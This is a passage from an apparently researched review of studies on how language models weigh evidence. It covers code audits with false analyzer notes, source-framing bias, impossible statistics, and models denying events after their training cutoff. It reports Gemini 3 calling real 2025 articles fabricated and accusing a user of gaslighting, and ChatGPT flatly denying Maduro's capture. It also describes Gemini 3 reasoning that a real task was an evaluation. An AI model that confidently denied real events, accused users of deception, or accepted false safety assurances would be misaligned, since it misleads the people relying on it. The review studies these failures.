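Liu and Gao matched true and false claims in both directions only in the code audits. In each audit, a model read one function, a short self-contained piece of a C or C++ program, and decided whether it contained a security flaw. The functions came in pairs, one with a known flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it. Many of the flaws were missing checks. For example, a program with room for 256 items should refuse a request for item 300. If it doesn't check the number, it may read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch.

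The model usually also received notes from an analysis program, which listed risky operations and the checks that protected them. Some notes were false assurances that a flawed function contained the missing check, and others were false alarms that a repaired function lacked a check it had. The model could refute either kind by reading the code. Liu and Gao compared the effect of each false note with the effect of true notes about the same operations. The study covered 916 pairs of functions and 16,572 audits, with eleven model configurations from four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI).

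DeepSeek's chat model found 75 percent of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64 percent when given false assurances. Four of seven models tested later lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration and sometimes raised it. The chat model correctly cleared 67 percent of repaired functions with true notes and 79 percent with false alarms, apparently because the alarm made it look for the check, which it then found.

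The models' written answers fit this explanation. DeepSeek's chat model disputed the note in 80 percent of its answers to false alarms and 28 percent of its answers to false assurances. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, the figures were 61 and 24 percent. After an alarm, models typically quoted the check that protected the operation and called the note a false positive. After an assurance, they often repeated the note as fact and moved on.

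Accuracy can hide how much a model defers to the notes, because one that already calls nearly every function vulnerable has little room to move. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts toward its own claim, compared with true notes:

asymmetry = shift toward "safe" after false assurances − shift toward "vulnerable" after false alarms

The asymmetry is zero if models follow both kinds of note equally, and it can't exceed 2. Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, so they fixed the analysis before running it on seven new models. False assurances moved those models' verdicts toward "safe" by 0.11 on average, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The mean asymmetry, calculated from unrounded values, was +0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. Six of the seven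 models had a positive asymmetry.

The seventh, Kimi K2.6, called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes. Alibaba's Qwen-plus, one of the first four configurations, also looked like an exception at first. It disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms, and the false assurances didn't lower its accuracy. But on a later set of 300 pairs, they reduced its accuracy by 11 points.

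#### Could the models have caught the false assurances?

A model can refute a false alarm by finding the check that is supposedly missing, but to refute a false assurance it has to establish that no check exists, which may be harder. Liu and Gao tested whether this difficulty explains the gap by asking DeepSeek's chat model only to verify the claims in the notes, without auditing the function. It refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms, so it could catch most of the errors it had been accepting. Difficulty may still explain part of the gap. In 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim in 48 of the repaired functions but only 36 of the flawed ones.

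The model also wrongly refuted 2 percent of the true assurances and 45 percent of the true warnings. If every claim it didn't refute counts as accepted, signal detection theory gives a discrimination (d′) of about 2.8 for assurances and 0.9 for warnings, and a threshold (c) of about −0.7 for assurances and +0.3 for warnings. The model was therefore stricter with warnings, and also much worse at telling true ones from false ones.

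Some extra strictness toward warnings could be justified. Real analysis programs raise so many false alarms that developers often ignore them, and a model could learn from what developers write to treat warnings as unlikely to be true. But in this experiment, according to the instructions, the analysis was exact for the function's own code. Doubting warnings also doesn't justify leaving assurances unchecked, especially when the harm from a missed flaw can far outweigh the effort of a second look.

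This is good evidence of asymmetric doubt, but every alarm claimed that something was missing and every assurance claimed that something was present. The models may have been responding to that difference instead of to danger and safety. A further experiment could reverse the pairing, with alarms such as "line 20 releases this memory a second time" and assurances such as "nothing releases this memory twice." If models then checked the assurances and accepted the alarms, the difference between absence and presence would explain the original result.

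#### Remedies

Liu and Gao first tried changing how they presented the notes. The most promising of four versions labeled each assurance as something "to verify." With this label, DeepSeek's chat model found 82 percent of the flawed functions despite the false assurances, up from 64 percent. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38 to 45 percent, which could easily be chance. The first result was probably inflated by luck, because they picked the best version using the same functions on which they measured its success.

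Other changes did no better. Asking the model to quote the code before relying on a note produced a smaller gain that wasn't statistically significant. Printing the relevant line of code next to a false assurance didn't help, even though the line contradicted the note. Removing all assurances didn't help the model either, and it lowered its score by 10 points when the notes were true.

A separate verification step worked better. The model checked every claim against the code in one request, then audited the function in the next with a list of the claims that the code contradicted. Liu and Gao fixed their prediction in advance and tested this method once, on 300 new pairs. DeepSeek's chat model's detection of flaws rose from 54 to 66 percent with false assurances and did not fall with true notes. Qwen-plus's detection rose from 78 to 84 percent with false assurances and fell by 5 points with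 true notes, but chance could explain both changes.

In earlier development tests, showing the model which claims had been refuted raised accuracy by 13 points, while silently deleting those claims raised it by only 6. The remedy doubles the number of requests, and only one of two models clearly benefited. Still, that model's improvement fits the finding that it could recognize most false assurances but usually didn't check them.

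### Suspicion and exoneration in a mystery story

Models may not generally prefer reassuring claims, although the code audits might suggest they do. In a small pilot reported in *WORTH Benchmark*, Zou and Xu (2026) had models read original mystery stories, select the sentences that were key clues and name the characters involved. Eight models read the second story five times each, producing 37 usable answers. In 31 of them, the models named the same wrong set of characters. Of two adjacent sentences in that story, the models selected the one that cast suspicion 25 times and never selected the one that pointed to innocence.

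In this pilot, the models accepted the alarming evidence and passed over the reassuring evidence. But mystery writers deliberately make suspicion prominent and hide the facts that clear a suspect. The models were also looking for people to name, so they may have favored sentences that pointed at someone. With only two stories and no results yet from human readers, the pilot shows at most that models can fall for a writer's misdirection, not that they doubt reassuring evidence more than alarming evidence.

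### The same text with a different author

A model may also judge identical words differently depending on who supposedly wrote them. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model rated its agreement with 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. It rated each statement once without a source and nine times with different stated authors, for 192,000 ratings across the four models.

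When the statements had no source, average agreement was above 90 percent. When the researchers attributed them to "a person from China," DeepSeek's average fell by 6 points. On international politics it fell by 24 points, compared with 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for o3-mini. Mistral's fell by about 5, which wasn't statistically significant. In one example, DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China." The model reasoned that a Chinese person should agree with the One-China principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China.

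DeepSeek gave no good reason to trust the Chinese author less. It reasoned about what the author ought to believe, which has no bearing on whether the statement was true or well argued. If anything, people who contradict their own government's position are more likely to be sincere. General distrust of Chinese authors can't explain the results either, because on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed with statements attributed to a Chinese person about 1 point more than with unattributed ones.

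This meets the definition of selective skepticism, since the text was the same and the label gave no good reason for doubt. It is weaker evidence about evidential standards, because the models rated their agreement with short opinions and didn't assess any studies. In a press release carried by the German science news service idw, the researchers advise users to ask the same question with and without the source, which would expose the bias. They also suggest having the model score evidence and logic separately, but their experiment didn't test whether this reduces the bias.

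### Justifications for and against a claim

The largest apparent asymmetry comes from a study of fact-checking, *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026). It used LLaDA-8B, a small model that fills in the blanks of a text in any order instead of writing from left to right, so Devasier could set one part of an answer and have the model supply the rest. For each claim, he supplied the wrong verdict and had the model write a justification for it. He then removed the verdict, hid giveaway words such as "true" and "unsupported," and had the model choose a verdict based on the justification. The model followed 85.6 percent of the justifications that argued against the claim, but only 26.6 percent of those that argued for it.

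Devasier suggests two explanations. Hiding words probably damaged the supporting justifications more than the refutations, because a refutation still contained words like "hoax" and "satire," while a word like "confirmed" is ambiguous without its context. The model may also have learned that claims examined by fact-checkers tend to be false.

In this dataset, that prior was correct. The model's accuracy was 17.2 percent on true claims, 73.4 percent on false ones and 57.3 percent overall, which implies that about 71 percent of the claims were false. Many of the justifications were also poor. When Devasier forced a wrong verdict, the model's justification contradicted that verdict 44 percent of the time.

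When the model received justifications written by people, it chose the right verdict 97.1 percent of the time. Even if all its errors had been on true claims, it would still have accepted about 90 percent of the true claims. The gap between 85.6 and 26.6 percent therefore probably reflects a reasonable prior combined with damaged text, so it is not good evidence of asymmetric doubt. The result also comes from a single small model of an unusual kind.

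### Statistics that cannot be right

Models can also trust a source too much because it sounds careful. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Amazon researchers Pradhan and Goley studied how six models combine sources that disagree. They wrote workplace chat threads in which four sources estimated a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. They varied how one source, an analyst, presented an estimate, and then asked the model for its own.

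Some versions contained an impossible statistic. In one, the analyst had studied 2,400 customers and estimated that 75 percent stayed, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03 percent. The usual formula gives a much larger margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

The analyst's margin was 0.03 points. Achieving it would take about 8 million customers.

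When the models saw this claim alone and were told to review the statistics, they identified the error at least 95 percent of the time. They were less reliable on the other two subjects. Depending on the model, they noticed in 20 to 97 percent of reviews that a correlation in public-health data was too high for such imprecise measurements. They noticed in at most 23 percent of reviews that a p-value was impossibly small for a marketing experiment in 14 regions. The models also criticized every valid claim they reviewed, so a criticism counted only if it named the right flaw.

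In the chat threads, the same impossible statistics made the analyst more persuasive. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence like this:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means the model sided with the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's number. When the analyst disagreed with the other sources, the analyst's number alone had little influence. Adding a plausible description of the method moved the models' answers much closer to the analyst's. Adding valid statistics increased the analyst's influence further, and impossible statistics increased it about 74 percent as much.

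The analyst's description of a method from an unrelated field had almost no influence on the models, so technical language alone wasn't enough to persuade them. The models also seemed to treat the impossible statistics as credible, rather than merely shifting toward a precise number. When asked which source they would rely on most, they chose the analyst 76 to 100 percent of the time if the claim included impossible statistics, compared with 7 to 36 percent if it was a bare number.

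Sometimes a model pointed out the problem but still relied on the analyst. In one thread, the analyst estimated 49 percent while the others averaged about 82. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the narrow interval was suspicious and that "something seems off." It then estimated 52 to 55 percent, which gives an influence score between 0.8 and 0.9.

To look for a cause, Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two models whose workings are open to researchers. A classifier trained on one subject could tell whether the analyst's method was appropriate in another, with scores of 0.83 and 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. Similar classifiers could tell valid statistics from impossible ones when the models saw a claim alone, but fell to about chance when the claim appeared in a thread. The researchers suggest that published statistics almost always add up, so training gives a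 model little reason to check them, but they didn't test this explanation.

This is poor weighing of evidence, not asymmetric doubt. The researchers combined cases where the analyst's estimate was higher than the others with cases where it was lower, and nothing in the combined results indicates that the models were easier to convince in one direction.

#### A checklist of errors

Pradhan and Goley then tried to get the models to use the skill they had shown in isolation. A general instruction to evaluate the sources critically had little effect. Telling the models to check that the statistics were consistent reduced their trust in valid and impossible statistics by similar amounts in five of the six models. Finally, Pradhan and Goley gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for, such as confidence intervals that are too narrow. The table shows the analyst's influence before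 and after.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket skepticism, because every model that clearly lost trust in the impossible statistics also lost trust in the valid ones. The term fits the two larger Claude models well. Sonnet 4.5 became much less willing to believe an analyst whose statistics were valid. But GPT-5.4 lost very little trust in valid statistics, and the last three models in the table came to trust them more.

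The checklist also widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus 4.5. It therefore helped the models tell the two apart somewhat better, though it also led two of them to discount a lot of good evidence. The test was unrealistically easy, because someone who already knows which error a source contains has little need for a model to find it.

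#### Why rigorous-sounding denial carries weight

These results suggest how denialism could persuade a model. Someone who denies a well-supported conclusion usually disagrees with most other sources, and that is when the analyst's presentation had the most influence. When most sources agreed with the analyst, presentation made almost no difference.

Denialists also often write about methods, as the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism does. A model that gives credit for methodological language may rate that page as better supported than a health agency's one-sentence statement that vaccines don't cause autism. To detect the page's double standards, the model would need to do the kind of cross-checking that Pradhan and Goley's models neglected when they combined sources.

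Pradhan and Goley didn't test denialist texts, and their threads concerned invented figures about which the models had no prior information. Models are trained on a great deal of text about vaccines, so a strong prior should limit how much one page can sway them. The same weakness would also help a rigorous-sounding defense of the consensus. The effect favors denial only when the denialist's text sounds more methodical than the texts that answer it, which can easily happen when health agencies write short, plain statements for the public.

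Older models seemed to respond to different cues. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and three other models pairs of web passages with opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. Adding scientific references to a passage didn't make the models give its answer more often, but adding an opening line that said the passage was about the question did. It is better for a model to respond to a description of methods than to a line like that, because good sources usually do describe their methods. But the two experiments differ too much to establish that models have changed, since Wan and colleagues added references to web pages, while Pradhan and Goley described how an analyst had arrived at a number.

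### How models update on scientific evidence

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) measured the effect of evidence on models' confidence by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science, trivia and math questions with several kinds of evidence. Sound evidence made the models more confident and usually more accurate. Misleading evidence made them less accurate but didn't reliably reduce their confidence. On math problems, misleading evidence cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 8 to 2 percent, while its stated confidence rose from 74 to 93 percent.

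Some of the evidence gave the right answer for a bad reason, such as a guess or a vague memory. The models often adopted these answers, and two of the study's three measures of confidence rose somewhat, much as they did with sound evidence. The models did respond to some differences in quality: they were more confident when the evidence came from an authoritative source than when it came from an anonymous post. Kim and colleagues didn't compare equally good evidence for opposite conclusions, so their results show that the models weighed evidence unreliably but can't establish that they doubted one side more than the other. Both models are now far behind the best available.

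*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on real biological data. Its benchmark contains about 96,000 hypotheses, for example, that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true.

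Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true one a higher probability about three-quarters of the time. But their probabilities were generally too low. When the researchers scored these probabilities by squared error, neither model did significantly better than a constant answer of 50 percent.

The models' low probabilities may have come from a sensible prior rather than excessive skepticism. The researchers had selected the hypotheses so that half were true, probably a much larger share than in an unselected list of drugs and genes. Telling the models to start at 50 percent made their probabilities somewhat more accurate overall but made their rankings worse.

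The models also revised their probabilities too much. When Qwen3 answered without reasoning first, its updates were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. Stronger models overreacted less. An earlier finding was the reverse, that models shift their beliefs less than Bayes' theorem requires, so the error seems to depend on the task. On average, results that supported a hypothesis raised the models' probabilities, results against it lowered them, and inconclusive results had little effect. Every model updated in both directions. These averages could still hide a difference in how strongly models respond to equally good results for and against a hypothesis, but the study offers much better evidence that models weigh results poorly than that they doubt one side more.

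Igoe and colleagues improved Qwen3's estimates by rewarding it for giving accurate probabilities, producing several versions of a model they call Ibis0. The best version reduced the average squared error to 0.177, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. Another version made updates of close to the right size. But a version trained on two areas of biology and tested on a third lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true, though its overall level of confidence remained sensible. This suggests that weighing evidence well depends on knowing the subject.

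### Too much trust in scientific claims

Models can also be less skeptical than experts in a field. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees to rate conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." It also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows how each group's ratings differed from laypeople's on a five-point scale, after adjusting for the conclusions' wording.

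| Group | Credibility | How widely the conclusion applies |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.24 | −0.48 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +1.05 | +0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.69 | +0.53 |

ChatGPT-5 rated the conclusions about 1.3 points more credible than biomedical researchers did, a large difference on a five-point scale. This doesn't prove that the model was wrong, because nobody checked the ratings against the truth. The conclusions came from leading journals and some have strong support from other research, so the scientists may have been too cautious.

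Peters and colleagues also asked how best to report a single statistically significant result about a treatment. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52 percent of the time, while 6 percent of the human participants did. One study rarely justifies such an unqualified claim. Most people preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment," and so did DeepSeek.

A model that accepts scientific claims too readily can still be selectively skeptical. If it accepts a sentence because it reads like the conclusion of a journal article, it might also accept a false claim about vaccines written in the same style. Peters and colleagues used only published conclusions from leading journals, so their results can't show whether this happens. Adding discredited conclusions with the same wording to the test would show whether the models were responding to the science or to the style.

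## Why do models deny events that happened after their training?

Some models reject good evidence only because it is newer than their training data. In the two best-known cases, one model refused to accept the current year and another denied that a president had been captured.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day early, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). He wrote that it "refused to believe me that it is 2025," in a post quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Its training data ended in 2024 and search was switched off. When Karpathy gave it articles and images from 2025, it called them fabricated. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reported that it also accused him of trickery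 and gaslighting. Once it had access to search, Gemini found the date, expressed astonishment and apologized.

In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user describes showing an older Gemini model a picture from a security camera. The model responded that the year on the picture was wrong. The user played along and claimed to be from the future. The model's replies eventually accepted this, but they still gave the date as April 2024 and described the user as somehow sending it information from 2025.

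### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later Brian Barrett, executive editor of Wired, asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT denied both the attack and the capture, replying, "That didn't happen." It blamed the supposed confusion on things like "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation," as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

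Perplexity, a search service built on language models, answered that the question's premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025." Anthropic's Claude and Google's assistant got the story right, which they could only have done by searching.

According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), the version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Its training data therefore didn't cover the previous 15 months and couldn't show whether Maduro was still in office in January. ChatGPT nevertheless treated one answer as established and the other as misinformation.

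### The mistaken prior

Both models answered as though no time had passed since their training data ended. In terms of Bayes' rule, their prior probability that nothing important had changed was close to 1. With a prior that strong, contrary evidence mostly lowers trust in its source and barely changes the original belief, as in the earlier calculation about studies of uncertain quality.

The prior is wrong, and a model could work this out without seeing any recent news. People use a model only after developers have collected its data, trained it, tested it and released it, so every question arrives after the cutoff. For example, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 with a stated cutoff of January 2025. If people use such a model evenly over the year after its release, the average question arrives ten months after the cutoff, and none arrives in the first four. A model with no other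 clue to the date should guess that the date is well past its cutoff.

The capture of a president is rare, and knowing the date doesn't make it likely. But its absence from the training data is no evidence against it. A historian can doubt a battle that left no records because a real battle would have left some. Data that ends in September 2024 would contain no record of an event in January 2026 whether or not it happened, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

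But the question is evidence that the capture happened. Suppose there was a 1 percent chance that the United States would capture Maduro during those 15 months, and that people are 200 times more likely to ask about his capture if it has happened. Being asked then multiplies the odds by 200, from 1:99 to about 2:1, or a probability of 67 percent. These numbers are guesses, and a lower ratio would leave the capture improbable, but no reasonable choice of numbers would justify answering "That didn't happen." The model could have replied that its information ended in September 2024 and that it needed to search.

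### How the doubt becomes immune to evidence

Suppose a model without search assigns odds of 1 to 10,000 that the year is 2025. Suppose it also assumes that one user in 100 would show it a fake 2025 article if the year were still 2024, and that any user could show it a real one if the year were 2025. The first article multiplies the odds of 2025 by 100, to get 1 to 100. The model then assigns a probability of about 99 percent that the user has shown it a fake.

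The second article may not help at all. Someone who has faked one article might well fake another, so the model assigns a high probability to a second article whether the year is 2024 or 2025. If it treats a hoaxer as certain to produce the next one each time, the likelihood ratio of every further article is 1, and a thousand articles leave the odds at 1 to 100. If the model had started with a 95 percent probability that its training year was over, the first article would have raised the odds to 1,900 to 1.

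The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the fault is in the assumptions about the prior and about a hoaxer who never stops. If the model allowed a 10 percent chance that a hoaxer would stop before each new article, its belief could change, though it would take another 44 articles to bring the odds to even.

This also explains why search helped Gemini more than Karpathy's articles did. A user can hand over forged articles but can't easily plant them across the web. But search only helps if the model trusts the search tool. If it suspects the results are simulated too, it can explain away anything it finds. Its doubt is then unprincipled, because it can't say in advance what evidence would be enough to convince it.

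### Signs of the prior inside models

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), Stanford researchers used two methods to measure what year models assume it is. They asked models directly, and they looked at verb tense. After "In 1960 there," a model is likely to continue with "was." The first year for which it prefers a present or future verb is, in effect, the year it treats as current.

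Before it was trained as an assistant, a small open model called OLMo2-1B gave widely varying answers when asked what year it was. After that training, it answered 2023 every time, which was also the most common year in its assistant-training data. When the researchers trained the model on the same data with 200 added to every year, it answered 2223. Developers can therefore unintentionally train a model to state the wrong date confidently.

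Stating the date in the system prompt only partly corrects this. A model that van Adrichem and colleagues had trained to use such a prompt stated the year they gave it 94.6 percent of the time, but shifted its verbs to match only 1.7 percent of the time. For the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 100 and 53 percent. Choosing the wrong tense is very different from calling a news article fake, and the study didn't test whether one leads to the other. But it shows that a model can repeat the date it was given and still write as if it were earlier.

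Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested denial more directly. They collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that were too recent to be covered by any of the seven models' training. When a model rejected a claim without evidence, they showed it accurate evidence. For comparison, they also gave the models accurate evidence against mistaken beliefs about older claims, and false evidence against correct ones. The percentages below come from the study's before-and-after error rates.

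| Model | Accepted new events | Corrected older mistakes | Misled by false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 25% | 53% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 52% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 27% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56% | 27% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 43% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% | 32% | 49% |
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 34% | 69% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 corrected about half of their older mistakes but accepted only a quarter of the new events, as a strong prior against recent news would produce. The other five models showed the opposite pattern. The two sets of claims came from different sources, so the comparison isn't exact. All the new claims were true, so a model that answered "true" whenever it saw supporting text would score perfectly. That may be why Llama3-8B did so well on new events, since false evidence often misled it.

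### Training against false premises

Developers train models to correct mistaken questions and resist manipulation, partly to reduce sycophancy. An assistant that accepted every report of a coup would be dangerous, but if a model's training data ends in 2024, a user who insists that the year is 2025 looks like someone trying to manipulate it. Perplexity's objection to "the premise of your question" sounds like a result of this training. The wording is only weak evidence, because a model without the training might also deny the event. A better test would compare versions of the same model before and after the training.

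Newer models readily suspect recent news when someone raises the possibility that it is fake. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave four models the date and 975 news passages, one at a time, and asked whether each passage was fabricated. One in five was fabricated. The models flagged 92 to 100 percent of the fabricated passages, but they also flagged many genuine ones: 20 percent for GLM-5.3 Flash, 42 percent for GPT-5.6, 53 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 68 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Nearly three in four of the passages Claude flagged were genuine.

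Zhang and Stadie conclude that the models can't tell fabricated articles from genuine news, but their results suggest that the models are quite good at it and set too strict a threshold for accepting an article as real. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Their skepticism also depended on the request. When three of the models used a fabricated article to make a forecast, without being asked whether it was authentic, their explanations seldom questioned whether the event was real. Zhang and Stadie didn't run the same check on genuine news from before the models' cutoffs, so it isn't clear how much of the suspicion came from the passages being recent.

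### Suspicion of being tested

A model may also dismiss recent events because it assumes the conversation is a test. In the LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the writer describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI. In its summarized chain of thought, the model called the newsletter "a purely fictional scenario," reasoning that the system prompt's date, 18 November 2025, was in the future and that GPT-5 wasn't a real model. In another conversation, it denied its own existence.

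The suspicion has some basis, since developers do put models through many invented scenarios. But in this case the model inferred that the newsletter was fiction partly from the date, so the suspicion seems to result at least partly from the mistaken prior. Once suspicious, the model can explain away further evidence against that prior. In early 2026, some users reported that Gemini 3 Pro treated real search results as satire or a simulation in its reasoning, though its final answers were usually right.

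### Failure to search

Marcus says ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture because a language model's knowledge stops when its training does. CJR objects that a cutoff alone would make the answers consistently outdated. When the Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT Wired's question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center blames inconsistency in when ChatGPT searches. Marcus had found the problem apparently fixed within hours, so OpenAI may have intervened instead, but either way ChatGPT could answer correctly without new training.

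A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud." CJR took this to mean that the system had assigned fewer resources to the question, which could have led it to answer from old data.

A missed search explains why a model lacks the news, but not why it denies the event when it could say that it doesn't know. The mistaken prior explains the denial and may also contribute to the missed search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces instructions extracted from a version of GPT-4.1. They tell the model to search whenever it would otherwise refuse to answer because its knowledge "might be out of date." A model that is sure nothing has changed has no reason to refuse, so this rule wouldn't make it search. (The same instructions also list news as a subject to search for, which should have covered a case like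 Maduro's.)

Most assistants search for answers to most questions about recent news. In *Look It Up* (2025), models searched for 87.5 to 93.9 percent of the questions that required it. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), Pathirage and Srijomkwan asked models 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for over 90 percent of them. Mistral Small searched for only 20 percent, although it answered correctly 38 of the 39 times it searched.

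GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast also did better when a question contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent." Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored the models from −1 to 1, giving credit for searching and then answering correctly. Both models scored about 0.84 with a time cue and just under 0.6 without one. A user who asks about breaking news may not think to include a time cue.

A model can also give an outdated answer after searching. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and several open models on facts that had changed since their training. With search, 86 to 95 percent of their answers to plain questions were correct. In August 2026, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. It had searched once, received 18 results and opened none of them. In tests where every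 model had the same search results, 6.4 percent of answers were outdated when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3 percent when it opened and cited one.

Walters and colleagues also examined the internal computations of three of the open models as they named the current club of a footballer who had changed teams. The prompt contained both an outdated statement and the player's current Wikipedia page. When two of the models answered incorrectly, the new evidence had at first put the new club ahead of the old one, but the old club overtook it in the final stages of processing.

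### How models behave past their cutoff

Without search, many models admit that they don't know about recent events. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news from 2021 to 2025, such as who had been shot outside a New York hotel. They told the models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if necessary. On events after each model's knowledge ran out, GPT-4o declined to answer 99 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 95 percent and Grok 4 77 percent. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 percent of the time and usually guessed. The instructions invited models to admit ignorance, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary conversation.

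Models also give inaccurate estimates of where their knowledge ends. Grok 4 put its cutoff at November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the drop-off in its knowledge that Pęzik and colleagues found. One likely reason is that people keep writing about events for years afterwards, so the training data contains relatively little about the last months before a cutoff. If a model estimates the current date from how much of its training data covers each year, its estimate will be too early.

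In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared what models knew with what they claimed to know, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, stock prices and interest rates. GPT-5 chose the right answer for 76 percent of the facts that counted toward its score but claimed to know only 38 percent of the full set. When the researchers told it to assume an earlier date and make a prediction, the share of outcomes it claimed to already know fell from 39 to 1 percent, while its accuracy barely changed. The date in the prompt therefore affected what GPT-5 claimed to know much more than what it knew.

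Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing for events after mid-2021, but its answers still indicated knowledge of events until early 2023, seven quarters later. This kind of error is more likely to lead to denial, because a model that overestimates how far its knowledge extends may treat an event missing from its memory as one that never happened.

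## How should an assistant treat expert consensus?

An assistant answering a medical or historical question relies on what researchers have found, and often on whether they agree, because it can't rerun the trials or interview the witnesses. Consensus is agreement among most qualified researchers on a question, reached through evidence. Developers give their models different instructions about how far to trust consensus, and those instructions can affect which claims a model doubts.

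### Why agreement is evidence

Suppose 20 researchers study a claim separately, and each has a 60 percent chance of judging it correctly. One favorable judgment is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. If 15 researchers accept the claim and 5 reject it, the 5 rejections cancel 5 of the acceptances. The remaining 10 acceptances each multiply the odds by 1.5, for a combined factor of about 58, which raises the probability of a claim that started at 50 percent to about 98 percent. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a version of this result for juries in 1785.

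Researchers also have reasons to look for one another's mistakes, since overturning an accepted view can make a career. Suppose critics have a 50 percent chance of exposing a false claim each decade and never overturn a true one. A false claim would have a one-in-eight chance of lasting 30 years, so a claim is eight times as likely to last that long if it is true.

Researchers are only partly independent, because they take similar courses, use similar instruments and read one another's papers. If there is a 10 percent chance that some shared error would lead the whole field to accept a claim even if it were false, the likelihood ratio of the field's agreement can't exceed 10, whether the field has 20 members or 20,000. Adding a different method helps more than adding people. If a second method has an independent 10 percent chance of misleading everyone, both will mislead them only 1 percent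 of the time, and the limit rises to 100. The Holocaust death toll is well supported partly because Nazi reports and population counts are prone to different errors.

### What weakens a consensus

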